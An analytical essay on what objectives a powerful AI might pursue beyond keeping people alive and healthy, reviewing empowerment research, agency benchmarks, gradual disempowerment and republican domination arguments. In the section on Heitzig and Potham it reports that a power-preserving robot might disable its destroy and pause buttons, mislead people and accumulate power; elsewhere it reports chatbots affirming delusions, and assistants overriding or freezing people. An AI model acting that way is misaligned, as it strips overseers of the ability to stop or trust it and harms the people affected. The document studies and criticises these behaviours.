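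Having many centres also prevents one community's gains from offsetting another's losses in a single total, but it can hide losses inside a community. The parent who buys the homeschooling package chooses for a child who may come to want whatever the package teaches. The main protection in this system is the option to leave, which does little to protect a child or a resident of the town.

### Whose list of goods?

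Any official list of what makes life good can impose one view of life on people who hold another. Laukkonen and colleagues describe Buddhist traditions in which flourishing means freedom from craving rather than accumulating pleasant experiences, and Confucian ones that stress harmony and duties to others. A hermit who has given up close relationships and savings because he thinks a good life requires it could score badly in two of the six domains on VanderWeele's questionnaire.

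Gloo's scores depend heavily on who writes the standard. Gloo also grades models by a Christian standard, using the same seven dimensions. In June 2026 the average score for faith was 80 by the general standard and 50 by the Christian one. Even the general benchmark is tied to one country, since its character questions are about "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020".

Defenders of such lists can reply that the lists include only what nearly everyone wants. This is a good reply for health and friendship, and VanderWeele chose his domains by that test. But people who agree on a list may still disagree about how much each item matters, and even people who began from the same framework have produced different lists. VanderWeele regards a religious community as one route to flourishing, not as a domain of its own. Gloo made faith a seventh dimension, while Ruan and colleagues added the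 health of the planet and have no separate dimension for character.

A second reply is that a shorter list is not neutral. Judging the town by its four figures treats company and self-government as if they didn't matter, even though the people there care a great deal about both. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly point out that safety rules contain value judgements people tend not to notice. I think this means designers can't avoid controversy by measuring only survival and health, though it doesn't show that any particular longer list is right.

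Laukkonen and colleagues would answer the objection by letting people choose among many lists. They concede this isn't neutral either, because a system with many centres has to protect liberty and disagreement, which some cultures reject. Someone must also decide what no community may do to its members.

How much a list imposes also depends on what people use it for. If a statistics office publishes figures on loneliness, the hermit can ignore them. A system rewarded for raising everyone's relationship score has an incentive to send him visitors, move him closer to his neighbours or talk him out of his beliefs. An imperfect list is therefore much safer as a warning than as a target for a powerful AI. But a warning helps the town's residents only if someone who sees it can change what the system does.

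## Could an AI aim to preserve people's choices and power instead?

The town's residents can't act on a warning because they have no power over the system that runs their lives. Designers could make that power part of the objective. An AI that aimed to keep people able to choose would not have to decide whether the hermit is right to live alone, as long as he was able to continue or stop. But its designers would have to define power precisely enough to score it.

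### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a definition in 2005. In AI research, *empowerment* is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the situation they end up in:

E(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here s is the person's present situation, A is what they do, and S′ is the situation that follows. H measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S′) is how uncertain an observer would be about the result without knowing what the person did, and H(S′ | A) is how uncertain the observer would be after finding out. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the person's possible actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that those probabilities serve only to score the situation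 and don't predict what the person will do.

Suppose a resident of the town stands in a hall with four doors and can go through one.

| Where the doors lead | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four different rooms | 2 bits |
| Three rooms, because two doors lead to the same one | 1.58 bits |
| One room | 0 bits |
| Four different rooms, but half the time the system ignores her choice and picks a room at random | 0.45 bits |

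In the first case, an observer who doesn't know which door she took has four equally likely rooms to consider, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and learning the door removes all of it. In the third case, there is no uncertainty to remove. Interference reduces the score quickly. In the last case, she still reaches the room she chose 62.5 percent of the time but has lost more than three-quarters of her empowerment.

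This measure avoids two problems with scoring people's feelings. A button that isn't connected to anything adds no bits, even if a resident believes it works. Because the formula doesn't include what she wants, the system can't raise the score simply by persuading her to want less. The score may also reflect something people care about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, cite studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

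### Helping without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test the idea with real people. It began with a simulation in which heavy blocks trapped a person on a grid. A robot could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. One version of the robot guessed the person's goal from their movements, and another tried to increase the person's empowerment.

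When blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid, the empowering robot got them to their goal in every trial, in 4.8 steps on average. The guessing robot also succeeded every time, in only 2.6 steps, when it had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. But it succeeded in only 55 percent of trials when the list left out the right goal, and in 50 percent when it treated every space as a possible goal. It sometimes pushed a block onto the person's goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence that it was wrong.

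Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play a difficult video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags, with help from an AI copilot that couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the copilot instead used how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one trained without this measure. They agreed more strongly that the first copilot made parts of the game easier. They also tended to report more control with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

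The substitute works less well in complicated settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore trained a system to estimate *effective empowerment*. This is the information a person's actions carry given how that person actually behaves, rather than the most they could carry. They tested the system in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a program imitating the human player. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the helper acted at random and 5 with the method of Du and colleagues. The gains over a random helper were smaller in two other kitchens (72 against 59, and 8.4 against 6.0).

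Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average level of success at whatever people are trying to do. They assume that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. Real goals are not, because hardly anyone wants some of those outcomes, such as spending the afternoon in the corner of a kitchen.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write software. Such assistants often write a long block of code that goes wrong partway through because they guess at a decision the programmer hasn't made yet. The researchers trained an assistant to complete text only as far as another copy of the model could predict it. The trained assistant writes the routine parts and stops where the programmer has a real choice.

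Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length. Seventy-eight percent said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333. These figures imply that each programmer accepted roughly 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other, so most preferred the assistant from which they accepted fewer suggestions overall.

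The study covered only two short programming puzzles, and its method is only loosely connected to the formula, since it uses predictability as a rough upper limit on how much the programmer's next keystrokes could influence the program. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from doing what is obvious and leaving the rest to the person, a simple rule that doesn't need the formula.

### When helping one person weakens another

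In all these experiments, the AI helped one person and nobody else was present. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach their own goals on a grid of 25 squares, while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

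| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it guessed the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants did this in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and sat on the goal for the rest of the game. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user would never need to go there. An assistant that guessed the user's goal was able to freeze people, and it froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant had already allowed for the bystander's random movements, so it had less to gain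 from stopping them.

These rates count any loss, however small, and the researchers looked only three moves ahead, so the table doesn't show how much control bystanders lost. But it does indicate that the objective matters more as the assistant gets more capable. An assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment increased the bystander's in 52 percent of the layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user then reached fewer goals, so somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's.

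### A fair measure of human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a rule for making that decision. The rule measures a person's power by the goals they could achieve, not by the information in their actions. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, allowing for human mistakes. It then squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm of the sum.

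Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable results. Someone who can choose between two certain results has a power of log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. If each choice instead leads to a coin toss between two results of its own, there are four possible results, each with a probability of ½ if the person makes the choice that can lead to it. The person's power is then log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham convert each person's bits back into an effective number of options, x, and score the population as

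−(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Going from one option to two raises this score by ½, while going from 100 to 101 hardly changes it. If two residents have two options each, the score is −1. If the AI takes one option from the first resident and gives the second a million options, the score falls slightly below −1, so the AI has a reason not to do it. Heitzig and Potham chose the rule partly because it protects a person's last choice from being traded for any increase in one other person's power.

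The formula protects a person's last choice less well when many other people stand to gain. Three residents with two options each score −1.5. If one of them drops to a single option and the others rise to five each, the score improves to −1.4. Heitzig and Potham (2026) show in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that designers can strengthen the protection by raising each x in the formula to a power ξ. Gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 people who start with two options each then can't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. To protect a resident from the combined gains of the other 49,999 people in the town, ξ would have to be about 15.6. At that setting, the AI would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options.

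In their one small experiment, a simulated person stood behind a locked door, and a robot that didn't know where the person wanted to go learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. It did this in all five training runs. The rest of their evidence comes from mathematical analysis of simple situations. In these, the robot would limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes when they choose from a long menu. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. It would also make binding promises about how it would respond to people, because they can achieve more when they know what the robot will do.

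Binding promises would matter a great deal in the town because they would reduce the system's power over the residents. If the system opened every door but could lock them all tomorrow, the residents would have plenty of options but still be under its *domination*, meaning it could interfere with them at will.

The same analysis predicts some alarming behaviour. If the robot had one button that paused it and another that destroyed it, it would usually disable the second, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might disable the pause button too if it thought its help was valuable enough. It might mislead people about what others were likely to do if false beliefs helped them coordinate. And it might gain more power than it gave to anyone else, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham point this out and call for an independent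 search for further faults. I think disabling a button is a serious fault, because people most need to be able to stop the robot when it is wrong about how much it is helping.

### Options nobody wants and power people would give up

A measure that ignores what people want will count options they don't care about. Choosing between 1,000 wallpapers gives a resident about 10 bits of empowerment, while choosing whether to stay in the town or leave for good seems to give her only 1 bit. Leaving would count for more over a longer period, because it would open up thousands of further possibilities. But a system that looked only a short way ahead, as most of those in the experiments do, would score higher by offering her the wallpapers than by offering her the chance to leave.

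Designers could give more weight to goals that people are likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest something like this as a compromise between their approach and one that learns each person's goals. This would address the wallpaper problem, but the system would again need to find out what people want, and so would have a reason to influence what they want.

People also choose to give up options. Du and colleagues found that when they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. It kept the craft in the air, where it could still go almost anywhere, and so prevented the player from landing. Myers and colleagues describe the same problem in family life. Having a young child limits where parents can go on holiday, so an assistant that aimed only to preserve people's options would try to stop them from having children. It would treat marriage, a promise or a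 monk's vows as losses for the same reason.

One could allow a person's power to fall whenever they have freely chosen to give it up. I think this is the right exception, but the objective then depends on distinguishing a free choice from one the AI has produced.

### How following people's intentions can weaken them

Many AI safety researchers want systems that do what people intend, which would seem to leave people in charge. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it would not. Their argument has three steps:

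1. People's intentions are partly products of their surroundings, and a powerful AI would be a large part of those surroundings.
2. Satisfying simple, predictable intentions is easier than satisfying complicated ones.
3. So a system that aims only to satisfy intentions will tend to make them simpler, and people will end up with fewer goals and fewer ways to pursue them.

This can happen even if the AI doesn't seek power or deceive anyone. People may not notice it, because they can feel in control when they aren't. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that a system with enough data might one day anticipate and pre-empt people's choices. They cite brain-imaging experiments in which researchers predicted simple decisions better than chance, several seconds before people made them.

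The third step is the weakest. Carroll and colleagues showed that several ways of scoring changeable preferences give a system that can change people an incentive to do so, but whether it succeeds depends on how easily people change. The brain-imaging results are also less worrying than they sound, because people can choose freely even when their choices are predictable, as when a friend correctly guesses what someone will order for lunch.

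Mitelut and colleagues would add a separate term for agency to the AI's objective. This term adds up the value of the goals open to everyone affected and applies a penalty whenever a goal becomes less valuable or harder to reach. With a large enough penalty, no economic gain could make up for the loss. They accept that calculating this for everyone isn't feasible and suggest checking actions against basic human rights instead.

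The proposal would trouble someone who wanted to avoid defining a good life, for two reasons. First, it counts only goals that promote well-being, so somebody must decide which goals those are. Second, Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to judge what preserves people's agency instead of people judging it themselves, because people can't foresee the consequences of a superhuman system's actions. The system in the town would then be judging its own treatment of the residents.

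### Do today's chatbots support people's agency?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI assistants respond to requests that bear on agency, which the paper defines as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. One AI model wrote the requests, 500 for each of six behaviours. Another scored each answer out of 10, deducting points for listed faults. The averages below cover 25 models, the newest from 2025.

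| Behaviour | Typical request | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Contains one false claim among many true ones | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
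| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Better models did not reliably score higher. The newest models from several companies asked far more clarifying questions than older ones. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent for maintaining social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, yet they were the worst at respecting unusual values.

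The low averages partly reflect a contestable idea of agency. If a stressed user asks a model to decide whether she should quit her job, the model scores higher on the benchmark if it hands the decision back. She might argue that delegating a decision is also a way of exercising control. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about such cases. When 468 people scored a sample of answers, they agreed with one another less than the AI judge agreed with their average. The researchers also warn developers not to use the scores as a target. Like Gloo's flourishing benchmark, the test grades single answers and can't show whether anyone's life changed.

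Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude using a method that protects users' privacy. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, or signs that a conversation could weaken someone's hold on their own beliefs, values or actions. Claude sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a grand destiny. It sometimes gave definite moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. It also wrote entire personal messages about sensitive matters, which users seem to have sent word for word.

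Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were substantially more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. Disempowerment potential also became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it. Training a chatbot on those ratings would therefore tend to make the problem worse, as with sycophancy.

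The study measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may have asked for it and been happy with it, and a transcript can't show whether she would otherwise have written something closer to her own views. The rise over time may also reflect changes in who uses Claude and what they use it for.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose most of their power even if no chatbot misled them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may strike, withhold taxes or mutiny if they are mistreated. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, institutions that replace people will tend to outcompete those that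 don't, and people will lose the leverage that came from being needed.

Losses in one area can then lead to losses in another. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and so to pass laws that would keep people in work. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen through ordinary incentives, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any hostile system, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe. Such a process may lead to something like the town, since the residents there have nothing to withhold.

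One of several objections is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If regulation, war or a shortage of computer chips held AI back, institutions might keep needing people long enough to adapt. That is possible, but AI has kept improving quickly, so anyone raising this objection needs to give some reason to expect an interruption.

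A second objection is that AI systems loyal to their users would warn them and help them resist. This would help if everyone had such a system and could act on its advice. But a company's AI could serve its owners faithfully by replacing the staff, and each owner might have to replace staff to stay in business, even if all of them disliked the overall result. Preventing this would take laws or agreements that bind everyone. Advice from AI could make these easier to reach, but people would still need enough power to enforce them.

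Critics can also point to pensioners, who in many countries are well treated and have considerable political influence although they do no paid work. However, they vote in states that still depend on their working children, and they rely on laws that other people enforce. Their example shows that some people can keep their rights after they stop being economically useful, but not that those rights would last if nobody were useful.

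I find the argument about incentives persuasive, but I'm much less certain that those incentives lead to catastrophe, because people have often changed institutions that stopped serving them. People would find such changes easier to make while the institutions still depended on them.

Measures of individual power could miss this kind of loss. A resident might gain hundreds of personal options every year while the town as a whole lost the ability to replace whoever runs it. One vote almost never decides an election, so losing it would barely lower her measured power. Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could also measure what groups of people could achieve together. Such a measure would capture the loss of elections, but the number of possible groups grows so fast with population that nobody could score them all.

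## Where does the comparison between kept animals and people fail?

The argument from kept animals depends on its third line, that people under a powerful AI would resemble kept animals in the relevant ways. People differ from hens in many ways that could be relevant, such as having elections that they could lose. A difference weakens the argument if it makes survival and health a better guide to how well people live than they were to how well animals lived. Other differences leave the conclusion unchanged or strengthen it, but mean that people would need a different remedy.

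### People can answer questions

Brambell's committee guessed wrong about which wire floor hens would prefer, and it took an experiment to correct the mistake. People can say what they prefer, so they would tell a committee about a similar mistake the same day.

Because people can speak, it is much easier to find out what the town's four figures leave out, but reporting an omission doesn't add it to the figures. A system scored on survival and health has no reason to ask residents about anything else, or to act on their answers. Speech therefore mostly changes the remedy, since people can correct a bad measure if someone with the power to change the score listens to them.

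People's answers can also be harder to trust than a hen's choice of floor. A hen in a preference test gets whatever she chooses, so she gains nothing by bluffing. People who know that a system will act on their answers may exaggerate. Suppose five residents of a house want it heated to 17, 18, 19, 20 and 24°C, and the system uses the average of their requests. If everyone is honest, it sets the heating to 19.6°C, but the resident who wants 24°C can get it by asking for 46°C. If the system uses the middle request instead, it sets the heating to 19°C and she gains nothing by exaggerating. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that rules of this kind reward honesty when each person has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it, but few questions about how to live are that simple.

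Fear can distort answers too. Sparrow expects people who live with a superintelligence to have a strong incentive to pander to it, much as employees learn to anticipate the wishes of a boss who can make their lives miserable. Residents who depend on the system for food and housing might say they are content because complaining seems risky, even if the system has never punished anyone. Confidential surveys by an independent body would help people answer with less fear, but they wouldn't correct for answers that the system has changed through persuasion. The town's designers would still need evidence that doesn't depend on what people say.

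### A horse and a gymnast

People make and revise plans for their lives, which may make captivity worse for them than for most animals. Cochrane (2009), in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?*, argues that most animals have no intrinsic interest in liberty, meaning that it improves their lives only when it brings them something else, such as pleasure or relief from suffering.

Cochrane thinks that most humans do have an intrinsic interest in freedom, and gives two examples. Truman Burbank, in the film *The Truman Show*, has a pleasant life with good friends and a loving wife, but doesn't know that they are actors and that his life is a television programme. The other example is a slave whose upbringing has made her want above all to serve her master. Truman is happy and the slave gets what she wants, yet most people think both would be better off free. Cochrane explains this by saying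 that humans are autonomous, meaning they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Truman and the slave have this capacity but can't use it.

Most animals have desires, but there is little evidence that they can reflect on those desires and change them. Cochrane is unsure about great apes, whales and dolphins, and suggests giving them the benefit of the doubt. He compares breeding and raising a horse for show-jumping with breeding and raising a human for gymnastics. Even if the trainers are kind, the gymnast loses the chance to choose her own life. Cochrane thinks the training harms the horse only if it suffers, because a horse can't choose its own life.

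In *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, Schmidt (2015) grants that freedom may be only a means to other goods for animals, but denies that keepers could therefore provide those goods directly and ignore freedom. He uses the philosopher Ian Carter's distinction between specific and non-specific value. An option has *specific* value if it leads to a particular good. Freedom has *non-specific* value if having more options is valuable even though nobody can say in advance which of them will matter. For example, a woman who wants to teach has a reason to prefer a choice of ten careers to a choice between teaching and nothing, because she may want something else at forty.

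Schmidt gives three reasons why freedom has this kind of value, and applies each to animals:

- Wants change over time. A grown pig needs different things from a piglet.
- Keepers often don't know what an animal wants, and they can't ask. Even two cats may differ in how much they want to go outside.
- Animals that can't control sources of stress may become passive and helpless.

He adds that animals often can't understand why people confine them. A commuter on a packed train knows that the journey will end, but a caged monkey on its way to a laboratory doesn't.

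Schmidt's example of a free animal is Tommy, a dog he knew in Santiago, Chile. A family fed Tommy, but he came and went as he liked, barked at cars, visited the neighbours and sometimes walked Schmidt home. Schmidt thinks Tommy had better conditions for a good life than most pets. This is a single anecdote, and Tommy spent his days near traffic, so the example illustrates the argument more than it supports it. Another reply to Cochrane, *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, goes further and argues that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty that deserves protection.

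Cochrane and Schmidt would both object to the town. Schmidt's points about changing and unknown wants, like other practical arguments for control, get weaker as an AI gets better at prediction. Cochrane's reason would still apply in full, because the system would still be planning people's lives, even if it did so perfectly. So if Cochrane is right, evidence from animals understates what people would lose, which strengthens the argument's conclusion.

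Cochrane's case depends on people's reactions to Truman and the slave, and someone who thinks only feelings matter can reply that Truman is fine as long as he never finds out. Cochrane also doesn't think people have to decide everything for themselves. A resident who hates planning meals could leave them to the system without losing anything she cares about, but she would need to be able to take the planning back, because autonomy includes revising one's plans.

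### Could a kind AI dominate people?

A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave. Sparrow takes this idea from Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of *republicanism*, a theory on which freedom means not being at anyone's mercy. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as a series of numbered premises. With Pettit's definitions included, it goes roughly like this:

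1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
3. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does.
4. A party's power to interfere is arbitrary if the people affected can't effectively contest it.
5. People could not effectively contest the power of a superintelligent AI, even a friendly one.
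6. So a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people, and they should not want it to exist.

Line 4 rules out kindness as a defence. A government interferes with people when it taxes them, but on Pettit's view it doesn't dominate them if they can challenge its decisions. Sparrow adds that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it.

The obvious objection is that a benevolent AI with the right constraints need not dominate anyone. Sparrow considers three versions of such an AI. The first interferes only when this is in people's interests, which he thinks makes it a benevolent dictator. The second asks people what they want and does it, but if they can't stop it, they still depend on its willingness to keep asking. The third is designed so that it can never want to act against people's interests. Sparrow concedes that something like this could preserve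 freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as an agent. And if its designers had misunderstood people's interests, the limit would make their mistake permanent.

Luck finds the doubt about agency weak, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet are still agents. His main reply is a comparison with God. A perfectly good God would have even more power over people than an AI would, and they could never overthrow him. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. People who want a good God to exist will probably reject line 1 instead, and say they want freedom only to the extent that it allows someone to intervene for the right reasons. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy alien civilisations until its friendly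 AI stops it. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children adequate care and intimacy without having some dominating power over them.

These examples show that domination can be worth accepting, but not that it is harmless. Parents' power also shrinks as children grow up, and relatives, teachers and courts limit it in the meantime. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator, and Sparrow allows that people might have reason to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. The two still disagree about how much freedom is worth compared with what the AI would provide, and Sparrow's argument includes no way to measure that.

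The objection is more successful against line 5, because most AI systems are not superintelligent. If a system ran only the town's clinics, and residents could switch it off and replace it, it need not dominate them, however good it was at medicine. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that checks like these depend on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds. Central bankers know more about money than most legislators do, but legislators can question them, look at the inflation figures and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But they all depend on the overseers being able to judge the bank's performance, so they would all fail together if an AI far exceeded its overseers in everything.

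Rost concludes that redesigning institutions can't remove domination that comes from the gap in ability itself. The analysis covers only one AI, and Rost notes that several AIs with different aims might check one another.

Domination may not be bad for animals in the way it is for people. Schmidt asks why an animal should care about a power over it that nobody ever uses, though *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* argues that people could and should free animals from domination. If Schmidt's doubt is justified, a dog's contentment is no evidence that a contented person in its position would lack nothing. The difference then strengthens the case that keeping people alive and fed is too thin an objective. It also changes the remedy. Residents would need a way to overrule the system, because making them healthier or happier would not reduce its power over them.

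### Instructions from ants

People who write farm standards understand much more than the animals do. Brambell's committee knew about antibiotics and markets, while the calves knew only what the stall was like. If people wrote a standard for a superintelligent AI, they would be in the calves' position, knowing much less than the AI, but would also have to write the rules.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, explores this position by supposing that ants had somehow made humans serve them. The paper presents seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants under different arrangements.

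| | What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, because the humans never learned about it |
| 2 | Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside colonies in order to spear them |
| 3 | The same familiar tasks, but they can study the world in their spare time | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing new about it |
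| 4 | Only give information | The ants learn where to find food but can't understand infection |
| 5 | Act on their knowledge, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| 6 | Anything except change the ants' way of life | They put whole planets to work on protecting the ants, which never leave Earth |
| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues over whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light |

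Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory. Strict instructions keep the humans from giving the most useful help, and loose ones let them do things the ants would hate. The seventh approach may not even make sense, because an ant that could understand physics would be a very different creature.

A system can satisfy its instructions in a perverse way, for example by confining a whole town to bed to prevent accidents. Anyone can see what would be wrong with that, but the ants could not have imagined an anteater farm, and nobody could have explained it to them afterwards. People might be just as unable to imagine what a superintelligence would do to raise its score.

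Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy is strained. Humans and ants both evolved, whereas people are building AI, and he may have missed some better way to align it. He also considers that AI may not get far enough beyond people for the comparison to hold, in which case people, with effort and help, might still contribute usefully to its decisions. He isn't persuaded, because some things may be permanently beyond human understanding.

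People can judge some results without understanding how an AI achieved them. A patient can tell that her pain has gone without knowing how the drug works. Rost accepts that people could judge an AI by its record if it were only moderately more capable than they are, but warns that a far more capable one could anticipate and shape the measures they used.

People would also have an advantage that no farmer has had, because they know from experience what a human life is like. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI would lack this knowledge. People would therefore be better able than a farmer to say what makes their lives good, but less able to foresee what the system might do to them. This strengthens the case against any short, fixed objective, because it would leave out some things that nobody had thought to protect. Adding more items would help less than making sure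 people could keep revising the objective.

### No typical human life

Animal welfare standards rely heavily on what is normal for a species, which a new rabbit owner, for example, can look up. The Animal Welfare Act, which took effect in England and Wales in 2007, requires keepers to provide suitable housing, adequate food, protection from pain and the opportunity to behave normally.

Cochrane rejects a philosophical version of this approach, which holds that it is good in itself for an animal to do what its species naturally does. He thinks it confuses being a good specimen with having a good life. A stag that fights over mates is acting naturally, but if it loses and is badly hurt, the fight hasn't made its life better. Cochrane adds that hunting may be natural for humans, but having no wish to hunt doesn't make his own life worse.

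Welfare scientists can reply that they use normal behaviour mainly to find out what might be frustrating an animal. This works fairly well for hens, since nearly all of them want to nest, but less well for people, who may want to live as monks, sailors or parents of six. An AI instructed to secure normal human behaviour might treat a woman who didn't want children as a welfare problem.

This variety adds up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a standard fixes ten features of life, such as bedtime and household size, and that tastes on the ten are unrelated. If each setting suits 98 percent of hens, all ten will suit about 82 percent of hens. If each suits 80 percent of people, all ten will suit only about 11 percent of people.

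This difference weakens the case for copying animal standards, but it doesn't make survival and health a better objective for people. Everyone needs food and nearly everyone needs company, but the more people vary in what else they want, the more a list of shared needs will leave out. Designers would do better to give people resources and a wide range of options than to work out one ideal way to live and provide that. Schmidt argues similarly that people and animals should have more options whenever one rule has to cover many individuals.

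### A keeper with nothing to gain

Farmers have usually profited from the conditions that made animals' lives bad. Crowding saved money on buildings, and fast growth brought in more money even if it made chickens lame. An AI might have no use for anything people could produce, and so no reason to exploit them.

This weakens the argument. Good production figures went with bad lives on farms partly because the same conditions often caused both. Without that link, a high survival figure would be less suspicious.

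But keepers have also failed where there was little profit to be made. Romanian institutions weren't raising children for sale, yet many of the children grew up with serious and lasting harm. An AI that gained nothing from neglecting residents' friendships would have one less reason to damage them, but it would still have no reason to protect them if its objective didn't include them.

The AI's owners might also have something to gain. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that commercial pressure mostly helps, because developers and customers choose which systems survive, and they want friendly, cooperative ones. On this view, people are domesticating AI. The argument gives some reason to expect that AI won't be selfish, but less reason to expect that it will be good for people. Human selection also produced lame broiler chickens, and many users in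 the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

### Who sets the standard?

People could also stop being the ones who choose. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and proposed four guardrails:

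- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham hopes the G20, a group of major economies, will agree to a "Manchester Compact" on this basis while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. His guardrails are mostly about who has authority over AI and don't define a good life. He said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

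Officials, farmers and scientists wrote the standards for hens, and a hen has no reason to mind who wrote them if the standards are right. People might object to a standard they had no part in writing, even if it described their needs perfectly. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be the boss because they are the expert.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka narrow this difference by arguing that animals should have political standing too. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) wanted to move beyond a forty-year debate about animals' moral status. They think domesticated animals should be citizens, with rights to membership, representation and participation. In a later paper quoted in *Citizenship* (2014), they point out that these animals already live among people and under human government, and that domestication has made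 them dependent on human care. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) say that wild animals belong to their own communities on their own territory.

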